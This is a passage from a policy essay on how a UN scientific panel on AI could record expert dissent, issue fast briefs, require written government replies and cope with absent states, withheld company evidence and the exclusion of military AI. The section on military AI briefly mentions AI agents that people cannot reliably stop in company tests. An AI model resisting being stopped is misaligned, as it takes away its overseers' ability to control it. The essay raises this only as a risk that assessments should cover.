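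Bommasani cites a long-standing criticism that consensus pushes IPCC reports towards expected, quantified outcomes and may leave out more extreme possibilities. He adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A record of dissent would let a panel report those risks without pretending that everyone agreed. The record could also guide research. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, suggest that expert disagreement can prompt policymakers to look for ways to produce evidence faster.

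The Panel should require each dissenter to identify the sentence they dispute and give evidence against it. Dissents are less useful without these details. For example, the Irish representative on the advisory panel for the interim Safety Report recorded a concern that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". Readers can learn from this how one expert felt, but not which finding he or she doubted.

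The main danger is that a lobbyist will quote one dissenter and ignore the other 39 members. Printing how many members agreed and dissented beside each finding would reduce this danger but wouldn't eliminate it. Some members may also face pressure from a government or an employer to dissent or to keep quiet. A member with good reason to fear reprisals could ask the Panel to count their dissent without naming them, though frequent use of this exception would defeat the purpose of naming dissenters.

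### Report quickly and require an answer

The Panel already writes fast briefs, so governments don't have to negotiate on year-old evidence. It could improve them by publishing in advance what triggers a brief, such as a request from five governments in at least two regions or a vote by half of the Panel's members. It could also have two outside experts review each brief within a week.

Writing briefs quickly would still lead to more mistakes, and one bad brief could also discredit the annual report. That is the best argument for writing very few. Three or four a year would probably be enough, and the next annual report should confirm, correct or withdraw each one.

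Finally, unlike the Geneva format, the design would require every government to respond in writing to each annual report's headline findings within six months of publication. A government could accept a finding, dispute it with evidence, or explain why it did not apply, and would say what, if anything, it planned to do.

Answering would burden small countries, so regional groups could answer jointly on a two-page form. The lack of enforcement is a stronger objection. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments, so many replies would likely be boilerplate, and the states that matter most might well send nothing. Journalists and other governments could still use a public list of who had answered to see which states to press, which they can't do with five-minute speeches. The Co-Chairs of the Global Dialogue could invite voluntary answers in 2027, before anyone made them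 mandatory.

If the Dialogue stayed in May, a year could run like this:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| June–July | Governments send questions; the Panel publishes them and chooses |
| August–December | Experts write the draft |
| January | Governments comment |
| February–March | Experts revise, reply to comments and record dissent |
| Early April | The Panel publishes the report |
| May | Governments question the experts at the Global Dialogue |
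| By October | Governments answer the findings in writing |

Delegates would have about a month to read the report, compared with five days in 2026. The state that objected to the sentence on control could comment in January, read the Panel's reply in April and sign its own dissent. It could not remove the sentence, and by October it would have to explain in public which reliable methods it thought existed. If it had a good answer, the experts could use it the following year.

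The Safety Report could continue alongside the Panel as a more technical source, as the Carnegie paper suggests. The Panel should formally request the report and explain any disagreement with it. Otherwise governments will choose whichever text suits them.

### When a leading state stays out

The United States opposes the UN Panel, and a future Chinese government could leave it. The two countries hold most of the leading AI computing power.

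Morse and colleagues would automatically include the leading AI countries on their council, because excluding them would badly damage its credibility. A state could still refuse its seat, but no part of the combined design depends on any one government's consent, so the Panel could keep publishing. It should keep sending the absent government its drafts for comment, because a later administration may want to return, but it should not weaken findings to win that government back.

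The Panel would lose access to what that government knows from its own tests. The Panel could replace some of this information, because developers also answer to other authorities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act and a Californian law both call for developers to assess systemic risks, though the rules largely leave the methods undefined. Whatever companies publish as a result is available to everyone, including the Panel.

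An assessment can do less about the negotiation itself. Without the US or China, other governments could still agree on how to report incidents or what to require of the AI systems they buy, but they could not set an effective worldwide limit on training. The Panel's report would then be useful mostly for agreements among governments that buy AI systems, and the Panel should choose its emphasis accordingly.

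### When companies withhold evidence

A panel that only synthesises existing research can't order a company to hand over its test results, but it can make refusals public. Every year it could send the same written questions to each frontier developer and publish who answered in full, in part or not at all. Its findings could then include statements such as "Four of seven developers did not say whether they had tested this."

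Companies sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack is also useful to attackers. Pouget and colleagues therefore suggest trusted intermediaries, which would collect confidential data and filter, combine and anonymise it before passing it on. National AI safety institutes could play this role. Jackson and colleagues similarly recommend combining tiered disclosure with independent evaluation. For instance, a government tester might see the full results while the public saw a summary.

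Anonymity would give companies little protection because there are so few frontier developers. If one of five companies reported a serious failure, rivals could probably guess which one. Companies would then share less with the intermediary, unless a law required them to report or protected them from lawsuits over what they disclosed.

Governments could also collect the information themselves. In *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, published by The Global Observatory, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University compares four ways the UN gathers data on risk. In one, countries assess their own risks under common guidance and the UN compiles their reports. International bodies already use this method for epidemics, aviation and nuclear safety. The reports vary in quality and often come late, and a government might describe the domestic companies it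 backs too favorably. She thinks the Panel could start with a global assessment and add national reports over time. An independent observatory could also compare countries using the same measures, to check what governments report.

Until the Panel has better access, it should state what test would confirm or refute each important finding that rests only on a developer's word. It should not treat a missing result as a sign of danger, because the company may not have run the test. But it also should not call a system safe based on tests that nobody outside the company has seen.

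### When military AI is off limits

The General Assembly excluded military AI from the Panel's work, but developers can sell the same model to a hospital and an army. An AI agent that people can't reliably stop in a company's test will be no easier to stop in military use. In its brief on the Hugging Face incident, the Panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI).

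Asking for a wider mandate that covers military AI would probably be a mistake. Governments share little about their weapons even with allies, so the Panel would learn almost nothing, and several states might leave over the attempt. It is reasonable to accept the exclusion in order to have a panel at all.

Because the Panel's assessment excludes military AI, the Panel has to be careful with estimates of total risk. An estimate of how likely AI is to cause a major disaster could look reassuring only because it left out the military, and a minister could easily miss that. The Panel should state the exclusion beside every such estimate, not just once in the introduction. It can still report fully on how AI systems behave in civilian tests, including whether people can stop them, and delegates at arms control talks can read those results.
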